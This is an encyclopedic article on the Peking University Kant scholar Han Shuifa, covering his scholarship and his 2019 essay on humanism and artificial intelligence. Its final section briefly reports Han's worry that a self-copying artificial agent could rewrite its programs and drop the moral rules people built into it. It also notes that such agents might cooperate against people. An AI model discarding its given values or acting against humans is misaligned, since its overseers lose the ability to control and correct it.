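# Han Shuifa: Kant scholar at Peking University and writer on artificial intelligence

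## Training, academic posts and the Kantian background

Han Shuifa (韩水法, born 1958) is a professor of philosophy at Peking University. His main subject is the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and he also works on political philosophy and the sociologist Max Weber. In 2019 he published a long article on humanism in the age of artificial intelligence, and he has since returned to AI in lectures and a published conversation.

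Kant scholars have a particular stake in AI because Kant held that people have a worth above any price, and he rested that worth on their capacity to reason about what they ought to do. If a machine seemed to reason in the same way, his defenders would have to accept that it shares this worth or explain what it lacks. *The enduring legacy of Kant's philosophy* (Zovko, 2025), a conversation with Han in the journal *Distinctio*, records his view that Kant's theoretical philosophy, which deals with knowledge, anticipated many of the basic problems now debated in AI.

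### Career and posts

Han received his doctorate in 1988 from the Graduate School of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to Peking University's staff page, *Section of Foreign Philosophy*. His courses at Peking University have included Kant's theory of knowledge, ethics and aesthetics, the American political philosopher John Rawls, and the history of Western liberalism. He belongs to both the Department of Philosophy and the university's Institute of Foreign Philosophy, and listed both as his affiliation in *自由的四个层面* (Han, 2019), an article on four aspects of freedom.

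Han's chief honour is the title of Changjiang (Yangtze River) Distinguished Professor, which the Chinese Ministry of Education awards. Wang (2018), in *Han Shuifa*, dates his title to 2011. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Shuifa HAN* calls it the highest award for leading scientists in China. "Scientists" must here include scholars in the humanities, as the German word does.

It is unclear which of his posts Han still holds, because universities seldom date their staff pages. The most firmly dated list is from January 2018, when Wang reported on a lecture Han had given the month before at the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing. Wang listed him as director of the philosophy department's academic committee, member of the university's Department of Humanities and deputy director of the German Research Center. Peking University's undated profile, *HAN Shuifa*, adds that he directs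 the Institute of Foreign Philosophy. An undated page from Freie Universität Berlin adds that he is a corresponding member of the Seminar for Political Philosophy at the University of Tübingen and a board member of the Chinese Society for the History of Western Philosophy. Both pages mention the Changjiang title, so neither can be older than 2011. It is safest to treat all of these as posts Han has held, some of which he may since have left.

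Han's professorship is better documented. In September 2022, three of his colleagues, Zhao Dunhua, Shang Xinjian and Ye Chuang, had their retirement ceremony. The Institute of Foreign Philosophy (北京大学外国哲学研究所) reported it in *新闻报道 Events* within days of a lecture by Han on the study of consciousness. In October 2023, the year Han turned 65, the philosophy department (北京大学哲学系, 2023) still listed him as a supervisor for doctoral students entering in 2024, in both Western political philosophy and modern Western and German philosophy. The conversation with Zovko gives Peking University as his affiliation in September 2025, but this is weaker evidence that he still held the post, since retired professors commonly keep their affiliation.

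Han has also promoted "Hanyu philosophy" (汉语哲学), a young field named after the Chinese language. Its practitioners study how the form of Chinese affects philosophical thought, and what happens to ideas such as truth or being when they are translated from one language to another. Peking University set up China's first research centre for the field in 2021, according to *征文* (2024), a call for papers from the Institute of Foreign Philosophy. The institute's *新闻报道 Events* carried a report of the founding meeting in March 2022. The call names Han, Michael Beaney and Sebastian Sunday Grève as conveners of a round table on Hanyu philosophy at the World Congress of Philosophy in Rome in August 2024.

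### German philosophy at Peking University

Han's department has a century-old tradition of German philosophy. He told Zovko that its teachers were introducing German thinkers in the 1910s and running specialised courses by the early 1920s. Cai Yuanpei, one of the university's most celebrated presidents, was a scholar of German philosophy. From the mid-1920s, philosophers who had studied in Germany returned to China and strengthened the tradition. One of them, Zheng Xin, published a well-known treatise on Kant in 1946. Han recounts in *Kant in China*, a March 2021 essay from Freunde Kants, that the *Critique of Pure Reason* was translated into Chinese in 1935 and the *Critique of Practical Reason* in 1936.

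Han's account is mostly a chronology of books, people and courses, but the Kant scholar Deng Anqing explains why Chinese intellectuals took up Kant. In *论康德与儒家的“文明互鉴”*, an essay on what Kant and Confucianism can learn from each other, Deng traces the enthusiasm for Kant to the failed reform movement of 1898. He argues that Chinese intellectuals were trying to make a new culture and were drawn to Kant because freedom was at the centre of his philosophy. Deng notes that, oddly, Kant had no liking for Chinese culture.

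After 1949 the study of German philosophy at the university became closely tied to Marxism, and Hegel became its dominant figure. Marx had learned directly from Hegel, so anyone who wanted to understand Marx had to read Hegel, while Marxist writers tended to treat Kant with suspicion or condescension. Still, new Chinese translations of all three *Critiques* came out in this period, along with translations of Soviet and Western commentaries. Kant became central to the field only after the economic and political reforms that began in the late 1970s, but the shift was then rapid. Han received his doctorate in 1988, in the first decade of this revival, and contributed to it early with a new translation of the *Critique of Practical Reason*. By 2021, by his count, almost all of China's nearly one hundred philosophy departments taught a course on Kant, and Chinese journals were publishing more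 than 140 papers on Kant a year.

Peking University and the Goethe Institute jointly hosted an international symposium on Kant's moral philosophy in May 2004, according to the department's schedule, *纪念康德逝世200周年国际学术研讨会日程* (2004). The International Kant Conference of 7–10 June 2019 covered far more of Kant's philosophy. According to the department's programme, *会议日程* (2019), Han gave the opening keynote, on the contemporary theoretical significance of Kant's philosophy. Nine more keynote speakers followed over the next three days, including the leading Kant scholars Paul Guyer, Otfried Höffe, Manfred Baum and Béatrice Longuenesse. The parallel sessions covered topics ranging from geometry to migration and climate. Dieter Schönecker's talk, "Can Practical Reason be Artificial?", addressed a question close to Han's own later interests.

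The Chinese Kant Society, which has its secretariat in Peking University's philosophy department, was also announced at the conference. In April 2024, Peking University held a conference to mark the three-hundredth anniversary of Kant's birth, according to the Institute of Foreign Philosophy's *新闻报道 Events*. Han also gave a keynote at that year's international congress in Bonn, where he counted more than twenty Chinese scholars, a record, among over 700 participants. He and younger colleagues have since proposed to Dietmar Heidemann, the president of the Kant Society, that Peking University host the twentieth congress.

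### The Kantian ideas Han draws on

Kant set out his system in three books. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he examined what human beings can know. He argued that the mind supplies the basic forms in which anything can appear to us as an object, rather than simply receiving the world. We can therefore be certain in advance that nature as we experience it will obey the corresponding laws, for instance that every event has a cause. On this view, however, we have no knowledge of what lies beyond possible experience, such as God or an immortal soul. Han emphasizes the mind's own part in knowledge. He told Zovko that knowing is fundamentally an activity, and he faults the analytic philosopher John McDowell, an admirer of Kant, for missing this.

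The *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) is about action. Nature follows laws of cause and effect, but people also act on their idea of what they ought to do, and Kant argued that they can work out what that is by reason alone. Explaining how these fit together is one of the oldest difficulties in his philosophy, since a human being is both a part of nature and a free agent. In *启蒙的第三要义*, an article on Kant's idea of enlightenment, Han (2014) treats nature and morality as two different orders that the same reason constructs at different levels of experience. He does not regard them as equal in every respect, and puts the laws of nature first because without them talk of a free will would make no sense.

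Kant tried to bridge the gap with the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Much of what people judge, above all beauty and the apparent design of living things, falls under neither physics nor morals. In ordinary knowledge we have the rule first and bring the case under it, but in what Kant called reflective judgement we have only the case and look for a form or rule that suits it. In the lecture that Wang reported, Han illustrated this with the search for a partner. No book describes the ideal person, yet someone may by chance meet a man or woman who fits a purpose they could never have spelled out beforehand.

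Kant also summed up philosophy in a few questions, which Han later uses to frame the discussion of AI: What can I know? What should I do? What may I hope for? Kant added a fourth, "What is the human being?", and remarked that the others all lead back to it. He assigned hope to religion. Han, agreeing with Zovko, prefers to understand it as hope for human life in this world, and connects it with the Confucian ideal of a Great Unity (大同) of human society. But he doubts that any single philosophy will soon answer the questions about knowledge, duty and hope together, because of the gap between facts and norms. However much we learn about how things are, we still have to settle how they ought to be.

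Kant's answer to "What should I do?" is the categorical imperative, a command that applies regardless of what a person wants. One of his several versions of it, the principle of humanity as an end, forbids treating a person merely as a means. Passengers use a bus driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the job. Kant's own example of a wrong, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is someone who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. The lender cannot agree to that plan, because it works only if he does not know about it.

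Critics have long complained that Kant's ethics is purely formal, because it requires people to act on rules that everyone could follow but gives little guidance about which rules. Han replies that humanity as an end is the missing content. He also thinks it gives Kant the advantage over utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for welfare, because he holds that no norm that depends on consequences can be universal. This argument is too quick, since utilitarians also apply one principle to everybody, and only the action it recommends varies with circumstances. Han would have a stronger argument if he said that their principle protects no individual unconditionally, because a large enough benefit to others can outweigh anyone's interests.

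Han is more cautious than Kant about how far universal norms reach. He observes that many traditional virtues, such as diligence and frugality, have become matters of personal choice. In his view, a norm needs outside enforcement to hold for everyone, and morality cannot rely on such enforcement. He therefore counts norms of this kind, basic human rights for example, as justice. Even on justice, he expects only minimal agreement between states and fuller agreement within each one.

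A person may not be treated merely as a means because human beings have dignity. Kant distinguished dignity from price, since a thing with a price can be swapped for something of equal value and a person cannot. He grounded dignity in autonomy, literally "giving oneself the law", which is the capacity to set moral law by one's own reason instead of following appetite or someone else's orders. Han distinguishes between what has dignity and where the command to respect it comes from. The whole person, mind and body together, has dignity and is owed respect, so violence against the body already violates that dignity. The command to respect the person can come only from reason, because bodily instincts and inclinations differ from one individual to the next and cannot provide a law for all.

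Han reads the principle that "man is the end of man" as at least part of Kant's answer to the question of what the human being is. He insists that it applies to every human being, not just a favoured group. Kant's own wording in the *Groundwork* is broader and says that the human being, and every rational being in general, exists as an end in itself. This status doesn't depend on belonging to the human species, so a machine with its own practical reason would be a candidate for dignity. Han's version gives no basis for including such a machine.

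## Work on Kant, Max Weber and political philosophy

Han has written about knowledge and method for four decades. Peking University's philosophy department published his *Shi lun Kangde ren shi lun de fang fa*, a text on the method of Kant's theory of knowledge, in 1984. His keynote at the Bonn congress in 2024 was titled "Cognition and Meta-Methods". In between, he published on Weber, citizenship, equality and democracy. He also studies universities, and Freie Universität Berlin lists the development of academic institutions in contemporary China among his interests.

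### The thing in itself

Han's book on Kant is about the thing in itself, an object as it is apart from how we know it. The Taiwan Commercial Press published it in Taipei as *Kangde wu zi shen xue shuo yan jiu* in 1990, two years after his doctorate. Peking University lists a 2006 edition from the Commercial Press.

The idea follows from Kant's view that the mind supplies the forms of experience, since we then know objects only as they appear under those forms. Yet Kant also wrote that things in themselves affect our senses and so produce experience. His contemporary F. H. Jacobi soon saw that this was a difficulty, because to affect something is to cause a change in it, and Kant had confined our knowledge of causes to the world of experience.

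Interpreters still disagree about what Kant meant by things in themselves. On the "two worlds" reading, they are a separate set of objects behind the ones we perceive. On the "two aspects" reading, there is only one set of objects, which we can consider either as they appear to us or apart from how they appear. He Lei (2026) argues in *康德“物自身问题”的视角主义审思* that neither reading fully justifies the doctrine. He Lei also discusses Mou Zongsan, who translated Kant in Taiwan and held that the thing in itself is a concept of value, not of fact. He Lei thinks Mou was right to connect the thing in itself with Kant's ethics but misunderstood the problem.

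The doctrine owes much of its importance to its connection with ethics. Kant used it to reconcile freedom with natural causes. He held that natural laws govern only appearances, so the same person may be free as a thing in itself, although nobody can know this. The philosopher Li Zehou gives the thing in itself more weight than most. In *Epistemology*, Li (2018) places it at the centre of Kant's whole system, though he puts self-consciousness at the centre of Kant's theory of knowledge.

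Han's remarks to Zovko in 2025 relate to the same problem. He repeats Kant's claim that whatever we know in mathematics or physics independently of experience is something we have put there ourselves. But he adds that reality is also a significant part of knowledge, and that the crucial question is how reality enters into it. He also takes from Kant the view that there is no final or absolute knowledge of the world.

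### Knowledge and art

Han doubts that analytic philosophers can explain how reality enters into knowledge. He criticizes the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and McDowell, who built on Sellars's work. Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that raw sensation can justify a belief by itself. Seeing a patch of red gives people a reason to believe something only once they take it as something, such as a ripe tomato, which requires concepts. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell concluded that experience is conceptual from the start. Upbringing gives people a "second nature" that includes these concepts, so what they perceive can already count as a reason for what they think.

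Han finds Sellars's point reasonable and credits McDowell with renewing interest in Kant's account of the mind. But he complains that both men only describe what experience is like and mistake this for an explanation of how thought is possible. He also says that they argue from everyday personal examples and neglect established science, and that their theories risk collapse if a reader rejects their special vocabulary. He thinks recent AI has also exposed the limits of their models. His central objection is that McDowell fails to see that cognition is an activity.

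That objection identifies a real difference. McDowell agrees that judging is something we do, but he holds that our concepts operate passively in perception. When we look at a red tomato, we see that it is red whether or not we want to. He argues that if the mind were active at every level, nothing outside it could correct it. Han therefore needs to explain how reality can still constrain a mind that constructs its objects, a question he calls crucial and leaves for further work. His complaint about science fits Sellars badly, since Sellars held that science is the measure of what exists. It has more force against McDowell, who would reply that he is trying to dissolve a philosophical worry, not offer a theory of cognition.

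Han separates art from knowledge altogether. In the 2017 lecture that Wang reported, he rejected the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that art seeks truth. For Han, art arises when the free movement of mind and emotion works together with the discovery of a rule. He followed Kant's account of genius as the inborn talent through which nature gives rules to art. On this account, nobody can teach genius, and others can glimpse its rules only in the finished works, which then serve as models. Han and Gadamer are partly talking about different things. Gadamer's claim was closer to the idea that a tragedy can change how its audience understand their own lives, and he did not mean that artworks report facts.

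### Translating Kant

By his own account in the Freunde Kants essay, Han was the first to retranslate the *Critique of Practical Reason* after the reforms, ahead of Deng Xiaomang, whose version came out in 2003. In an interview with Karlsson (2021), in *Breakthrough in Chinese Kant Scholarship*, Deng says he first read the *Critique* in 1976, in a Chinese version that Guan Wenyun had made from English. He complains that all earlier translators of Kant rendered the same term differently from one sentence to the next, so readers without German could not follow the argument as a whole. Deng does not name Han, but the criticism covers Han's version too.

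The two men agree on how to translate one contested term, "transcendental". Kant calls an inquiry "transcendental" if it concerns the conditions that make experience possible, while "transcendent" means lying beyond experience. Deng defends the established Chinese term for "transcendental", 先验 (roughly "prior to experience"), against a newer rival, 超越论. Han also uses 先验, with 超验 for "transcendent", in a 2021 article on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He argues there that the dispute over these words reveals theoretical weaknesses in Chinese work on phenomenology.

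Han found it harder to translate the German word *Bürger*, the subject of his 2008 article on Kant's philosophy of law. Chinese has one word for a citizen with rights in a state (公民) and another for a townsperson (市民), while *Bürger* covers both. Han generally writes 公民 when he discusses Kant and 市民 when he discusses Weber. He admits that this is makeshift, since Weber often means citizens as well. Other translators have used a word for "bourgeois" (资产者), but Han objects that Chinese writers have mostly used such terms in a negative sense.

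### From townsman to citizen

Han published a book on Max Weber with San Min in Taipei in 1998. In the 2008 article he uses Weber to explain how a word for townsmen came to mean citizens. Weber found that the related word *Bürgertum* could refer to an economic group that included entrepreneurs and craftsmen, to members of a state who hold political rights, or to people of property and education.

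In Han's account, the political sense grew out of the economic one. Medieval townspeople in western Europe swore oaths to form communities with their own laws, courts and officials, which gave them at least a minimal equality. Chinese cities were far larger for a long time, but they were local centres of a unified state and did not begin as political communities founded by agreement.

Centralizing states later took away the towns' self-government. Han suggests that this may have helped spread townspeople's rights to everyone else. It first reduced townspeople to the level of groups with hardly any political rights, and this shared condition prepared the way for equal rights. The freedom to own property kept growing throughout. He argues that China had no parallel because most people in traditional China could already own property, so townspeople never became a privileged legal class, and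 市民 refers only to where someone lives or works.

Kant derived the concept of the citizen by argument rather than from history, starting from the principle that each person's outward freedom must be able to coexist with everyone else's. Han treats the relation of "mine and thine" as the basic case. If I may keep others off a field because it is mine, I must accept the same claim from them about their fields, so everyone has equal standing to own things. Without a state, however, ownership remains provisional, because people who understand the principle do not always obey it. To make ownership secure, they unite, enact laws that bind all of them and accept enforcement, and so become citizens. Han therefore sees citizenship as a legal form that people create, and natural individuals as only its bearers.

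Kant does not use the concept of a citizen consistently. In his official definition, a citizen has freedom under law, equality with other citizens, and the independence that qualifies a person to vote. Elsewhere he applies the word to people who are merely subjects of a ruler they did not choose. He also denies the vote to "passive" citizens, who depend on others for their living, and tells the people to endure a ruler's abuse of power. Han points out that this conflicts with the purpose of public law, which is to secure everyone's rights.

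Han solves this by sorting Kant's statements by context. The citizen who enters the social contract is an ideal and forms the core of the concept. The citizen as subject reflects the Europe of Kant's day, where even the French constitution of 1791 tied the vote to property. Han still finds a minimum of citizenship here, since these citizens were equal before at least some laws and could own property. The citizen of a future republic and, finally, the citizen of the world extend the ideal to everybody.

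Han's division explains the inconsistency better than it resolves it, because Kant defended his restrictions on principle, not as a description of Prussia. He argued that people who live under an employer's orders lack the independence to vote, and that no constitution can include a right to overthrow the authority that upholds it. Han claims only that his division resolves the conflict to a certain extent.

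### Democracy and justice between states

Han, who published an article on the concept of equality in 2006, also puts equal rights first in his account of democracy. In *The concept of democracy*, Han (2008) defines modern democracy by its citizens' equal share in basic rights that are compatible with one another. These citizens have the last word on the constitution, choose who will make and carry out the laws, and keep a final veto over the government. He treats majority rule as a derivative principle, because its validity depends on these elements. A majority therefore cannot legitimately vote away a minority's basic rights. But citizens also disagree about what the basic rights are, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that a majority vote is the fairest way to settle that disagreement too.

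Han has taught *A Theory of Justice* and *Political Liberalism* by Rawls, the best-known modern philosopher to build on Kant's political thought. But he distinguishes Kant's method from Rawls's. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, whereas Kant, on Han's reading, derives every other right from the single relation of mine and thine.

Kant also asked how far rights extend across borders. Kleingeld, in *Kant's Cosmopolitan Law*, observes that people often cite Kant's proposal for a federation of states but overlook his cosmopolitan law, which concerns the status of individuals in their dealings with foreign states. Han, however, includes these individuals in his account of world citizenship. He also stresses Kant's claim that law within states, law between states and cosmopolitan law all fail if any one of them does.

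In 2025 Han told Zovko that he expects only a minimal consensus on justice between states, partly because their different histories, religions and levels of development lead them to define basic rights differently. He added that a government has legal and economic means of guaranteeing basic goods to its own people, while the international order has few such means. Han thinks it obvious, for example, that the citizens of one country cannot have a duty to guarantee even minimal medical care to those of another.

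Yet Han asks Western countries for much more than a minimum on the environment. He says they should contribute more to environmental protection to offset the historical injustices they caused, and should help poorer countries develop and build infrastructure. These are demands of international justice, and many of the states concerned do not accept them. His position is consistent only if the minimal consensus describes what states will agree to and leaves open what they owe.

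### The dispute over Kant and race

Huaping Lu-Adler, who attended several of Han's courses at Peking University, is now a leading critic of Kant's views on race. In *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023), she treats racism as an ideology that scholars and teachers help to form, and asks what Kant contributed as both. He developed an influential scientific theory of race and taught demeaning descriptions of non-European peoples to generations of students. Her argument does not depend on whether he was personally prejudiced. Lu-Adler also denies that Kant's racism contradicted his moral theory. The theory concerns rational beings in the abstract, so Kant could hold it and still believe that some peoples would never develop their reason very far.

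The philosopher Charles Mills had argued more radically in "Kant's Untermenschen" (2005) that by "persons" Kant tacitly meant white people, and that he counted everyone else as less than a full person.

Zovko asked Han whether Lu-Adler had exchanged Chinese wisdom for American superficiality. Han did not answer directly, but he attributed the charge that Kant was a racist to the spread of "political correctness". His main argument was that the *Critiques* describe the capacities of human beings in general, and that neither they nor the political writings of the same period restrict reason to one race. He accepted that some of Kant's earlier remarks show racial prejudice, which he traced to the science of the time. He took *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) as Kant's final view.

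Han objects that critics use Kant's racial remarks to determine what his universal statements mean, when they could just as well use the universal statements to correct the racial remarks. Mills's reading is open to this objection, but Lu-Adler's is not, because she accepts that Kant stated his moral law for all rational beings.

Han's chronology is also a problem. He describes Kant's racial views as "pre-critical", meaning before the *Critique of Pure Reason* of 1781, with some later residues. But Kant in the Classroom's *Kant in Translation* dates Kant's essay on the concept of race to 1785, the year of the *Groundwork*. In a 1788 essay, Kant ranked Native Americans lowest among the races and Africans just above them. He may have changed his mind in the 1790s, as Kleingeld has argued, and he condemned colonial conquest in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, but he held the racial views while writing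 his major works on ethics. Han also cites praise for the intelligence of the Chinese in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, but this is weak evidence, since Kant's remark there is that China and Japan were wise to restrict European visitors.

Han also compares Kant's remarks on race with the fact that people often act immorally. The moral law applies to everyone even though many people break it, so observations about particular people cannot refute it. But someone who breaks the moral law is still capable of following it, whereas Kant wrote in 1788 that Native Americans were incapable of any culture, which is a claim about what they could become and not just how they behaved.

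Han is more convincing when he says that nobody should dismiss a whole philosophy for such views. Aristotle defended slavery and Confucius disparaged women, and both remain worth reading. Lu-Adler can agree, since her claim is about the content and influence of Kant's work.

Han also accuses the critics of blaming dead philosophers to lighten their own responsibility for racism today. If American scholars were serious, he says, they would return New York to its Indigenous peoples or make an Indigenous language official there, though he concedes that neither proposal is feasible or reasonable. The critics' motives, even if he is right about them, are not evidence of what Kant believed.

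## The 2019 article on humanism in the age of AI

Han's first known text on AI is *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), which the journal 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China) published in June 2019, the month he opened the Kant conference in Beijing. He does not seem to have lectured on AI before then.

By 2019 AI was already a popular subject among Chinese scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The State Council had issued a national plan for AI in July 2017, and papers in these fields then multiplied. Wuhan University's library (2021) counted 6,188 of them in leading Chinese journals between 2017 and September 2021. Newspapers discussed AI too. In May 2017 the program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 at Go. At a round table in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2017), the humanities scholar Yu Hai said that the match had made many people worry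 about human dignity, but that Copernicus, Marx and Freud had all wounded human pride before.

Han also points to Go and gene editing. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. Han writes that it went on to defeat the best human players, but it actually defeated earlier versions of AlphaGo that had done so. Han adds that scientists have already edited human genes. He names no case, but the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018.

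### Weak AI and artificial agents

Han uses "weak AI" to mean AI that carries out purposes people set and stops when they want it to. It can still far outperform people in particular fields, and by 2019 it was composing music and writing poems. Strong AI would learn, act and set goals by itself, and could do any intellectual work a human can. Han calls such a system an artificial agent (人工自为者). He rejects the common Chinese translation of "agent", 代理, because it suggests someone acting on another's behalf.

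Han asks whether an artificial agent would also have to maintain itself, grow and reproduce, as living things do. He reasons that it could hardly be a true agent if people controlled the conditions of its existence. This standard is too strict, since a prisoner depends on guards for food but still has their own goals.

Han reports the mainstream view of the time that no artificial agent would appear in the foreseeable future, because nobody could see how to build an AI with its own purposes, emotions and imagination. He also reports the opposing view that such agents are bound to appear, because weak AI seems to be acquiring broader abilities. He does not choose between these views, but he thinks philosophers should prepare for the possibility of artificial agents.

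If artificial agents did appear, human beings would be one kind of rational being among several. Han uses Kant's four questions to find what the various schools of humanism have in common, and the fourth, "What is the human being?", now becomes the hardest. He asks, but leaves open, whether a rational being must be biological and whether it needs feelings and a sense of beauty or only intellect. He suggests that people may keep a special advantage if a rational being needs feelings and machines cannot have them.

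He also writes that people will have to deal with the autonomy of other rational beings. Yet he wants humanists to secure humanity's exalted position, and he never considers whether an autonomous machine would have dignity in Kant's sense or what people would owe it. He could reply that a machine might set its own goals without being able to set moral law, but he would then have to explain why it could not do both.

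### The changing nature of the human being

Earlier humanists assumed that human biology had stayed the same since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Han thinks it is about to change. He uses the phrase "nature of the human being" (人的性质) instead of the usual word for human nature (人性) because he means people's biological make-up and intellect, not only their psychology and social character.

In Han's view, gene editing and implants change human nature directly, while AI changes it relatively, by ending the human monopoly on high intelligence. This relative change lowers humans' rank without making them less intelligent.

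People have long altered their bodies, from tattoos to blood transfusions and organ transplants. Han expects brain-computer interfaces, which would connect the brain directly to a machine, to change people much more deeply. He wrote in 2019 that the kind he had in mind was still limited to laboratory and animal experiments. If it worked, a person could add memories from a chip, or calculate without having learned how. Companies could manufacture mental abilities to order and upgrade them. Schools would have to change completely, since nobody could easily test which abilities were the pupil's own. Someone could also hide a back door in the device and use it to control the brain.

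Han calls a person altered by gene technology or implanted devices a synthetic human (合成人). He dates the first synthetic humans to the first surgical implants, so many people alive today already qualify. This makes the category too broad for his purpose, because the deepest problems he raises come from devices that replace a person's memories, and it also includes people with artificial hips, which don't affect memory.

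Han holds that, from a person's own point of view, memory is the only basis of identity. If people could store and exchange whole sets of memories, one body could have several identities in turn, and several bodies could share a single identity. He concludes that an individual would no longer have a unique personality and that the basis of free will would collapse, since people have so far ascribed free will only to a natural individual with one identity.

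His conclusion would cause problems in court. If a robber's memory of the robbery were moved into a stranger's brain, the stranger would remember committing the crime and the robber would not, but punishing the stranger would be absurd. This is a reason to doubt that memory alone makes someone the same person.

Kant doubted it too. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he compared a series of thinking substances to a row of elastic balls, each of which passes its motion to the next. If each substance could pass on all its states and its consciousness of them, the last would remember everything as its own. Kant denied that it would have been the same person throughout. Han does not mention the passage, although it bears directly on his case.

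Free will may also survive better than Han expects. For Kant, people are free because they can use reason to work out what they ought to do, and act on it. Someone with borrowed memories could still ask what they ought to do. The greater danger is that whoever chooses the memories may get the conclusion they want from that person, even if the person reasons well.

### The early humans who refuse to cook

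Han concludes that people should knowingly guide their own evolution, which until now has happened without anyone intending it. He accepts that nobody can predict where this will lead, but he does not find that depressing. Autonomy is the standing to make decisions about an open future, and it would have no use if everything were already decided. He says less about who would decide. Humanity does not act as one body, so in practice parents, companies and governments would make the choices.

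Han answers those who want to stop the process with a thought experiment in which the earliest modern humans have today's worries. Some oppose cooked food because it will give people larger brains and longer lives, and because a few exceptionally clever "super sapiens" will emerge and increase inequality. Others oppose building houses, which they say will destroy their culture. Others see clothes as a rejection of the human body, and complain that those who wear them will be able to survive in places where nobody else can. Han argues that if these objectors had won, there would be no civilisation and nobody to discuss the question today. Anyone who takes pride in civilisation, in his view, therefore approves of the people who went beyond what humans then were.

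This argument works against somewho rejects all change in human beings as such, but it is much less useful for deciding which changes to accept. People today descend from those who cooked and wore clothes, so they are naturally glad of those changes, and the descendants of people who went through almost any other change might feel the same.

Han's account of human biology is also inconsistent. He says that the earliest modern humans were anatomically identical to people today, but also that cooking gave them larger brains. Human ancestors used fire long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Houses and clothes mainly changed how people lived, and Han concedes that today's technologies, which alter people's biology, will change them far more. A child also cannot undo edits to their genes the way an early human could take off clothes.

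### Jonas and Habermas

The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas objected to altering human beings in this way. Jonas accepted genetic intervention only to prevent hereditary disease. According to Han, Jonas believed that human beings must not become the makers of human beings, and that human dignity and the ideal image of humanity (in religious terms, the image of God) were at stake.

Jonas also made an argument that does not depend on religion. People who are not yet born cannot consent or defend themselves, so those who design them have a one-sided power over them. The designers may be dead before their choices take full effect. Because the result is a person, nobody can scrap it if the experiment fails.

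Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), compared genetic design with upbringing. A teenager can argue with what her parents taught her and reject it, but she can't do the same with genes they selected. If they selected them to make her a musician, she may find it hard to see her life as her own, even if she likes music. Her relation to her parents is also no longer equal, because they made a permanent decision about her that she could never make about them. Han takes this to mean that such a child is unfree for her whole life. Habermas needs only the weaker claim that she may be unable to understand herself as the author of her life.

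Han replies that Jonas uncritically took what human beings looked like in his own time as the standard for all time, and that Habermas treats present society as permanent. Human dignity has developed over history, so Han thinks defending a rigid version of it belittles people's capacity to develop further. He adds that genetic engineering has so far only modified an existing biological basis and has centred on people as they are now.

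The reply is a fair answer to Jonas's appeal to an ideal image, since Jonas would have to say why this image should be the ideal. But it does not address his argument about power, or Habermas's objection to one person deciding irrevocably for another, which would stand even if human nature had changed many times before. Genetic engineering's focus on people as they are now does not help the reply either. Han himself says that the dispute is fiercest over editing reproductive cells, because later generations inherit the changes.

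A better answer is that nobody chooses their own genes anyway, and some changes, such as resistance to disease, would help a child whatever she wanted to do in life. That would justify editing for health more easily than editing for musical talent. Han does not apply Kant's principle of humanity as an end here, but it supports the same conclusion, because under it parents should ask whether a change serves the child's purposes or only their own.

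The article does not seem to have drawn a published reply, but later Chinese writers have addressed the same dispute over human enhancement. Gan Shaoping (2025), in *自然性与自主性*, argues that the principle of autonomy supports changing humanity's genetic inheritance, within limits set by the principles of non-harm and justice. Han's case would be stronger with limits of this kind. Wang Lingzhi (2026), in *“人性”能否作为支持或反对人类增强的理由*, argues that appeals to human nature cannot settle the dispute for either side. Opponents of enhancement say that unaltered genes make people human, and supporters say that human nature demands improvement. Wang's criticism also applies to Han, who is close to the supporters when he warns that a human nature unable to change will tend towards extinction.

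### Inequality and access

Han sees two ways the new technologies could divide people. AI removes many traditional jobs and creates others that demand more expertise, and he admits that nobody knows what will happen to workers who can never qualify for them. Enhancement is also expensive, and he warns that it will widen the gap between the strong and the weak unless everyone benefits from it.

The second worry is more serious than his brief statement suggests. Rich people could buy a better memory, use it to earn more, and spend the money on the next improvement. If they edited their reproductive cells, their children would inherit the advantage, and class differences would become biological. A government cannot redistribute genes the way it can redistribute wealth through taxes.

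Han answers that technology has produced inequality since people first used tools, and that they never gave up inquiry and invention because of it. He therefore wants to enable everyone to use equally good technology rather than prohibit it, and he calls for new principles of justice to go with this. He does not mention that the rich could also avoid a ban by travelling to a country without one.

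But wider access may come too late. A child born before her parents could afford the editing can never receive it, whereas a poor family that gets a new tool thirty years after a rich one can still catch up. Some advantages are also relative. If everyone's exam results improve equally, the same people still get the university places.

Han's call for everyone to have access to enhancement is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 claim that citizens of one country do not owe those of another even minimal medical care. On that view, a rich country would owe enhancement at most to its own citizens, and the gap between rich and poor countries could widen.

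### Can people keep up with machines?

A common proposal for making artificial agents safe is to build human morality into them from the start, but Han doubts this would work. An agent that can copy itself can presumably also upgrade the programs people gave it, and it might discard the moral rules in the process. This is a real problem, though being able to drop a rule doesn't give an agent a reason to do so. An agent whose own goal was to protect people would want to keep that goal, because people would be less safe without it. An agent would have more reason to remove a rule that merely stood in the way of something else it wanted.

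Han nonetheless rejects predictions of doom. People have so far decided AI's direction, which he calls their firmest foothold. He also suggests that artificial agents might need to cooperate and form societies, as human beings do. He cites the computer scientist Yorick Wilks against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a single superintelligence could control the world. The possibility of such societies is not very reassuring, since their agents could cooperate against people.

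Han's main objection to the pessimists is that they assume machines will improve while humans do not. They imagine that the human intellect will keep getting weaker, yet build ever stronger machines that eventually control it. Han thinks that people develop their own abilities by developing AI. If they stopped, he argues, AI would stay at its present level forever and threaten nobody.

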